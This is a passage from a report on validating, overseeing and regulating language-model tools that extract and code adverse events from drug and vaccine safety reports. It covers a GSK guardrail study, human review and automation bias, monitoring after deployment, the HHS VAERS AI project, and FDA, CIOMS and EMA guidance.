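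None of these checks finds events that the tool left out, but a second model could look for them by comparing the narrative with the record. CIOMS accepts the use of language models to grade output, but recommends using a strong model, ideally different from the one under test, and usually comparing its grades with human ratings.

### A test of guardrails at GSK

In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested guardrails on reports from GSK's safety database. GSK paid for the study and employed several of the researchers. The model turned Japanese case reports, including their structured fields, into English narratives. This is translation rather than extraction, but a wrong drug, event or date is dangerous in both.

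Researchers fine-tuned three models small enough to run on local servers, using about 131,000 case reports in four languages and some general translations. They chose mT5-XL, which did far better than the others on unseen reports. To test it, bilingual experts first checked the existing human translations of 210 Japanese reports, divided evenly among vaccines, general medicines and specialized products such as cancer drugs. Two safety experts then independently compared each of the model's translations with the checked version, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

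| Finding about the model's translation | Reports (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Incorrect or missing adverse event, or wrong outcome | 149 (71%) |
| Wrong date or time | 135 (64%) |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 127 (60%) |
| Contradictions | 86 (41%) |
| Wrong dose | 34 (16%) |
| Clinically accurate | 73 (35%) |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower rates for several errors, such as 66% for adverse events. A single mistake was enough to count, which is a strict standard for a long report. The bilingual experts judged only 125 of the 210 human translations (60%) correct.

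An earlier pilot had much better results. Reviewers found 16 of 20 translations acceptable and none with a wrong date or time. If the true rate of date errors was 64%, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be about one in a billion, so the reports, the model or the reviewers' standards must have differed between the two rounds. An office can at least rule out a change in standards by defining each kind of error in writing before its pilot.

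The researchers then tested three guardrails. One, the document check, is meant to flag input that isn't a safety report. It measures how far each new document's embedding is from those of the closest reports in the training data. The researchers tested it on genuine reports and 25 other documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The area under the curve was 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen outside document was rated more unusual than a randomly chosen genuine report 80% of the time. That is too weak for discarding documents automatically, especially since a report of a new reaction may also look unusual.

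The name check uses dictionaries to list the drugs in the Japanese report and in the English translation, then flags any drug that appears in only one. In 20 randomly chosen cases, it caught every drug name that the reviewers had identified as invented. Even if those cases contained 20 invented names, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The check also overlooked misspelled names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the translation. It worked less well on adverse events, where it reported many mismatches even in the human translations. The researchers suggest that event terms are harder to match because they contain more ordinary words.

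The uncertainty check uses entropy to highlight words for which the model spread its probability over many alternatives. Clinically accurate translations had higher average entropy than inaccurate ones. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident in the cases it was likely to get wrong. If an office had sent the least certain translations to reviewers, it would have tended to send the more accurate ones.

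### Which cases should go to a person?

Entropy did separate easier from harder cases in ALIGN, the coding system described earlier, so an office can't assume either way whether a model's uncertainty is informative. It can check by ranking the records in its own test set from least to most certain and counting the errors in the first 20%. The ranking is no better than chance if those records contain about 20% of the errors, but if they contain 60%, having a person review them will remove many errors.

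Some cases should go to a person however certain the model is, such as deaths, life-threatening events and records that fail an automatic check. The office also needs to check a random sample of the records that aren't sent to a person, because errors the model was confident about would otherwise remain in the data.

### Do reviewers trust the suggestions too much?

Human reviewers may miss an extraction tool's errors. CIOMS warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output, particularly from a tool that did well in validation. It also warns of the low-prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss an error when errors are very rare. As a tool becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can therefore become harder to catch.

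CIOMS presents no trial that measured either effect in safety staff, and says there is little experience of testing people and AI together in pharmacovigilance. The evidence from coding is indirect. The FDA experts mentioned earlier disagreed with very few of the existing codes they reviewed, perhaps partly because a plausible term is easy to accept.

CIOMS describes a drug company's pilot that shows how hard over-trust is to detect. Four experienced professionals, assigned at random, worked either manually or with fields that GPT-4 had pre-filled from source documents. The pre-filled fields saved an estimated 39% of the time, about 20 minutes per case. On average, 2.4 of the 69.4 data points extracted per case needed correction.

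The corrections include only the errors that staff noticed. If staff noticed only 70% of the errors, there would have been about 3.4 per case, and one would have remained in the average finished record. The published account doesn't give the number of errors left after review.

An office can measure how often reviewers catch the tool's errors by planting known errors among its suggestions in a training system, where the errors can't reach the real database. CIOMS suggests a similar exercise with simulated false positives. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for their detection rate is 60% to 78%. Reviewers may be more alert during an exercise than in routine work, so the real rate could be lower. The planted errors should include deleted events as well as wrong ones.

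Screen layout may also affect which errors a coder catches. Highlighting the phrase behind each suggestion makes a wrong code easier to spot, but it also directs attention to text the tool has already used rather than to events it missed. For serious reports, the coder could list the events before seeing the suggestions, though this would lose some of the time saved.

The most useful test compares the finished records of coders using the tool with those of coders working alone on the same kinds of reports. If coders are faster but less accurate with the tool, the office has to decide whether the time saved justifies the loss of accuracy.

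### Run the tool beside the existing process

The next step is a silent run, in which the tool processes every incoming report while staff code as before without seeing its output. This exposes the tool to the real mix of reports, including odd formats, scanned attachments and sudden increases in volume. It also shows whether the tool is affordable in daily use. For rare events, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends reporting the number of alerts, the false-alert rate and the resulting manual work, because summary scores can look good while staff face many false alarms.

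When the tool and the coder disagree, another person should decide who was right, without knowing which answer came from the tool. Events that both missed remain invisible, but the office can estimate their number. If the tool finds A true cases, the coder finds B, and C cases appear in both lists, the estimated total is:

N = A × B / C

Suppose the tool finds 90 true cases of fainting, the coder finds 80, and 72 are in both lists. The estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. Together they found 98, so about two are missing. This formula assumes that the tool and the coder miss cases independently, but vague narratives are hard for both, so the true number of missing cases is probably higher.

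A silent run also produces two complete sets of codes for the same reports, so analysts can calculate the PRR from each and see whether any signals appear in only one. Collecting enough cases of a rare event takes time. If an event occurs in 1% of reports, an office that receives 1,000 reports a week will see about ten cases a week and need about 30 weeks to collect 300.

### Monitor the tool after deployment

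A tool that passed its tests can get worse when the reports change, even if the model stays the same. A new vaccine, a new reporting form or reports taken by phone can all introduce wording that the test set lacked. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* takes its title from a term Embi proposed in 2021 for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare, much as regulators monitor medicines after approval.

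CIOMS suggests starting with a high proportion of human review and reducing it gradually as evidence of good performance builds up. The office can also automatically track figures such as the average number of events per report, the share of empty event lists and the share of records that fail a check. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to look at the reports, although the cause may be a real change in what people are reporting.

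Regular audits by human coders remain necessary, and their size determines what they can detect. Suppose the normal error rate is 5%, and the office audits 100 random records a month and raises an alarm if it finds ten or more errors. False alarms will occur in about one month in 35. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the audit will trigger an alarm in only about 55% of months. A larger sample, or pooling results over several months, would detect the change more reliably.

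The tool should be tested again after each change. CIOMS mentions keeping a set of inputs with known outputs and rerunning it each time. The office should also rerun the set after each new MedDRA version, updating the answers where terms have changed. Developers who keep adjusting the prompt to pass the same set will eventually fit the tool to those reports, so the office should regularly replace some of the reports. After a change, human reviewers should concentrate on the outputs it affects.

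The office should also decide in advance what to do when performance falls. In one of CIOMS's examples, a tool misses some serious cases, and staff review every report it classified as non-serious until they understand and fix the problem. The office therefore needs to keep enough trained coders to take over the work, even while the tool is doing well, or it can't switch the tool off safely.

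## Who uses such tools now, and what do regulators ask for?

No regulator or company appears to have publicly described routine use of a language model to extract and code adverse events from narratives. The documented language-model projects are still in development or at the pilot stage, and the AI tools in daily use do narrower jobs, such as finding duplicate reports. Regulators in the United States and Europe have published non-binding recommendations that cover extraction and coding tools. Manufacturers remain legally responsible for reporting adverse events, whatever software they use.

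### AI tools in routine use

CIOMS lists seven kinds of AI tool that pharmacovigilance organizations have adopted for routine use and described in public.

| Task | Where it is in use |
|---|---|
| Coding the names of medicines | VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of reports |
| Finding duplicate reports | VigiBase; FAERS |
| Sorting individual reports for review | Swedish Medical Products Agency; drug companies |
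| Sorting statistical signals for review | Various regulators, international organizations and companies |
| Predicting which drug–event pairs are real signals | VigiBase; Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance center |
| Grouping reports of similar events | VigiBase |
| Searching the literature for safety data | EudraVigilance, the European Union's database; Lareb |

None of these tools extracts adverse events from narratives. The coding tool handles only the names of medicines. CIOMS also uses "AI" broadly. Its earliest example is software from the late 1990s that combined disproportionality analysis with fixed rules to direct staff to particular drug–event pairs. A statement that a regulator "uses AI" for drug safety may therefore refer to technology much older than language models.

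The list is weaker evidence about drug companies, because CIOMS notes that many may rely on vendors' software that nobody has described in public. Most of the other published work is experimental. The work on language models includes summarizing case narratives, answering questions about product labels and drafting letters that ask reporters for more details. The company pilot described earlier, in which GPT-4 filled in case fields for staff to correct, is the closest to extraction.

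### The FDA's own work on narratives

Programs extracted data from FDA narratives before models such as GPT-4 existed. CIOMS cites a 2021 study on finding patients' ages in adverse-event narratives and a 2022 evaluation of a program that looked for sex, weight, race and ethnicity in FAERS reports. Another program, from 2017, used details from the free text to help detect duplicates. These tools look for a few predictable facts, which is much easier than finding every adverse event.

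In a 2023 discussion paper, the FDA saw potential for AI to automate the processing of individual reports, judge whether an outcome was serious, and classify reports by how likely it was that the drug caused the event. But its published work with large language models consists mainly of the summarization tests and the myocarditis study mentioned earlier.

### The health department's VAERS project

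The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes both CDC and the FDA, publishes an inventory of its AI projects. One entry, HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, describes an FDA project to build and assess a language model that answers reviewers' one-off queries about VAERS. These are the main details:

| Item | HHS's answer |
|---|---|
| Start date | December 2023 |
| Stage | Acquisition or development |
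| Developer | In-house |
| Data | VAERS adverse-event data |
| Demographic variables | Sex, age, race or ethnicity |
| Effect on rights or safety | Neither |
| Personally identifiable information | Not applicable |
| Privacy review | Ongoing |
| Information for review within the agency | Limited documentation |

The entry doesn't name the model or give any accuracy figures. It doesn't list extraction or coding as a purpose, or specify whether the tool would process narratives. A program can count reports of fainting after a particular vaccine by searching only the existing Preferred Terms, but to find patients who fainted before they left the clinic, it would have to extract that detail from the free text.

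Even a search of coded fields can return a wrong answer without any visible error. If a reviewer wants to know how many teenagers fainted after an HPV vaccine, the model has to choose which Preferred Terms count as fainting and whether to count follow-up reports separately. Displaying the query beside the answer would let the reviewer check both choices.

This entry seems to come from the 2024 inventory. In the 2025 inventory, which HHS released early in 2026, the tool was still not deployed but had a more ambitious purpose, according to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI* (2026), a republished Wired story. It would find patterns in VAERS data and generate hypotheses about vaccines' negative effects. It could influence which concerns staff investigate, so its mistakes would matter more than a search tool's. HHS does not appear to have announced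 the VAERS tool's deployment by early December 2026.

Scientists interviewed for the story were cautious. Jesse Goodman, an infectious disease physician at Georgetown University, thought language models might detect unknown safety problems, but expected many false alerts that skilled people would need to follow up. He added that the CDC had lost many staff. Leslie Lenert, who once directed the CDC's informatics center, noted that government scientists had used older language-processing methods on VAERS for years. He worried that some people at the FDA now treat VAERS as more than an exploratory tool.

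The story describes a case that apparently involved no language model. Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's vaccine center at the time, reportedly wrote a memo blaming the COVID-19 vaccine for the deaths of at least ten children, without citing evidence. FDA staff had already reviewed the VAERS reports of these deaths. Officials can read too much into VAERS without AI, and a tool that produces hypotheses quickly could make this more common, particularly if it doesn't link each hypothesis to the reports behind it.

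### The October 2026 announcement

On October 8, 2026, HHS announced four actions on vaccine injuries. Two were the plans described earlier, to pay physicians for VAERS reports and to let people report by phone. HHS also opened a clinic at the National Institutes of Health for people who report health problems after vaccination, and said electronic health records will have to capture vaccine-related adverse events. HHS (2026) said the actions were meant to improve how the government identifies, documents and investigates health problems.

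CIDRAP's news report *HHS launches new major vaccine injury intuitive* mentions no AI tool in the HHS package, and the VAERS language-model project began almost three years earlier.

Critics have focused on the quality of the reports. In his CIDRAP article, Scott objects that nobody would verify the claims for either the payments or the clinic, and argues that both would raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose. He does not object to making VAERS easier to use. Some medical organizations have also questioned how the public may perceive the initiative, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

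The package could still affect extraction tools by changing what the reports look like. Paid reporting would probably bring in more text from clinicians, and health records might supply templated text. Reports may also increase more for some vaccines than for others. The agency behind the proposed payments runs Medicare, so if the payments apply mainly to Medicare patients, reports on vaccines common among older people would increase the most, and analysts comparing vaccines would have to account for that.

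### A company example: GSK's literature screening

Drug companies have to search medical journals for adverse events involving their products, and staff do most of this by hand. The GSK test by Glaser and colleagues measured whether a commercial language model could take over part of the work. For each of 89 articles that a specialist had already assessed, the model had five tasks:

- decide whether the abstract contained a reportable adverse event
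- decide whether the abstract contained pregnancy information
- summarize the safety information in the abstract
- summarize the safety information in the full article
- decide whether the full article contained a potential safety signal

Besides answering correctly on adverse events and pregnancy, the model made no mistakes about which 29 articles contained a potential signal. All its abstract summaries were correct, but five of the 89 full-text summaries had errors, which the researchers attribute to complicated tables. That is a significant weakness, since trial articles often list adverse events in tables.

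Because the test is small, the true error rates could be as high as 10% for missed signal articles and almost 5% for false alarms on abstracts without an adverse event.

The model processed everything in 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 890 minutes for a specialist, a theoretical saving that the researchers put at about 97%. This excludes the time needed to check the output. If a specialist spent two minutes checking each article's results, that would take about three hours, and the saving in staff time would be 80%.

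The published account describes an assessment, not routine use. In the longer term, the researchers aim to stop having people review every article. The task is easier than processing VAERS reports because the text is professionally written and the model didn't have to choose MedDRA terms.

### The main documents on AI in drug safety

Three documents set out most of what regulators and experts expect from AI in pharmacovigilance: FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the CIOMS report, and a reflection paper from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which CIOMS summarizes.

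| Document | Status | Binding? | Does it cover extraction and coding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Still a draft | No, and the final version would not be either | Yes, if a company uses the output to meet its safety-reporting duties |
| CIOMS report, December 2025 | Final | No | Yes, for reports from any source |
| EMA reflection paper, September 2024 | Final, with more guidance planned | No, but it refers companies to existing rules | Yes, as part of managing adverse-event reports |

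None of the three sets a minimum accuracy for extraction or coding. They ask an organization to define what the tool is for, choose standards that match the risk, and keep evidence that the tool meets them.

### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

The draft covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, including vaccines. Its examples include identifying and processing adverse-event information for reporting after a product is on the market. It excludes drug discovery and uses that only make internal work more efficient, provided they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or study results. The draft would cover a model that supplies the coded events for a report to the FDA, but probably not software that assigns incoming reports to staff by language.

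The FDA wrote the draft for industry and other outside parties, so it doesn't set a standard for the agency's own VAERS project. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still lists it as a draft, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

The draft sets out seven steps. Its worked examples come from clinical trials and manufacturing, but the steps could apply as follows to a vaccine maker whose model proposes MedDRA terms for incoming reports:

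1. Define the question. Here, it is which adverse events each report describes.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence people will use. The model might propose terms for a coder, who reads every narrative.
3. Assess the risk that a wrong output leads to a harmful decision.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
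6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The third step determines how much evidence the company needs. Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision relative to other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. In one FDA example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home without 24-hour monitoring for a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, an AI system checks images of vials for the correct fill level, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. The consequences of an error are serious, but the model has little influence, so the risk is medium.

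By the same reasoning, a model that closes reports as non-serious without human review would be high risk, because a missed serious reaction could delay a warning. The risk would be medium if a coder read every narrative and checked the model's suggestions. If coders accept nearly every suggestion, the model has more influence than the company's documents show.

For the fourth step, the FDA suggests a long list of evidence and asks for more of it when the risk is higher. Several items would be demanding for a company that uses a language model:

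- Test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, and the company should explain any overlap.
- Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval.
- The company should describe how it made the reference answers and how well that method performs.
- If a person works with the model, the evaluation should cover the two together.
- If the company started from a pre-trained model, it should specify the data used for the pre-training.

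The last item is hard to satisfy because developers often don't publish their training data. A company could name the model and version it uses, and test it on reports received after the model's release.

The FDA lists several options for a company whose model is inadequate. The company can give other evidence more weight, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, or change the modeling approach. It can also narrow or abandon the intended use. For example, a vaccine maker whose model codes common events well but misses rare ones could keep using it for sore arms and fevers and have people code everything else.

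Companies don't need FDA approval before they use AI to process safety reports, and they can complete all seven steps without consulting the agency first. According to a footnote in the draft guidance, they generally keep their pharmacovigilance procedures on file and show them to the FDA on request, for example during an inspection, and they remain responsible for safety monitoring and reporting whatever technology they use. If a model misses a serious reaction that the law required the company to report, following the draft guidance would not excuse the omission.

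The FDA also discusses AI in pharmacovigilance with companies through its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, which began in June 2024. The program doesn't include advice on whether a company is complying with the rules.

### What CIOMS and the EMA ask for

CIOMS has no power to regulate. According to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, the group that wrote the report met 12 times between May 2022 and September 2025 and has finished its work. The group wrote broad principles instead of technical instructions because it expected detailed rules to go out of date quickly.

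The report covers more kinds of tool than the FDA's draft does. It applies to the collection, organization and analysis of individual reports from any source, and explicitly includes software that speeds up data entry or improves database searches. Its principles are therefore relevant to drug companies, to hospitals and public agencies that extract data from reports, and to tools like the FDA's VAERS project.

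Besides the tests described in the previous section, CIOMS asks organizations to disclose the kind of model they use, its expected inputs and outputs, and how people work with it. When they report performance, they should describe the test set, including how they chose the reports, and give examples of both correct and incorrect output. Few of the extraction studies discussed in this report provide all of this, and the HHS inventory entry provides almost none of it.

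CIOMS also warns that language models could make it easier to re-identify patients, and suggests assessing the effect on data protection before deployment. Running an open-weight model locally avoids sending narratives to an outside company, but doesn't remove this risk. A narrative without a name may still identify someone through a rare diagnosis, a date and a small town. If an office fine-tunes a model on such narratives and then shares it, the model may reproduce some of those details.

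The EMA's reflection paper also takes a risk-based approach. It uses "high patient risk" for systems that affect patients' safety and "high regulatory impact" for those that substantially affect regulatory decisions. It allows more flexibility in pharmacovigilance than in some other areas, for example for tools that score the severity of reports. But the company that holds the marketing authorization has to validate the model, monitor and document its performance, and include the model in the company's pharmacovigilance system. Use of the model also has to follow the EU's good pharmacovigilance practices, so a company has less freedom than the term "reflection paper" suggests.

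When CIOMS published its report in December 2025, the EMA was planning further guidance on AI, including in pharmacovigilance. In January 2026, the FDA published ten principles for good AI practice that its officials had developed with the EMA. The FDA describes them as principles that companies can consider when using AI to speed up the development of drugs and biological products, so they are voluntary and focus more on developing products than on processing reports about them.
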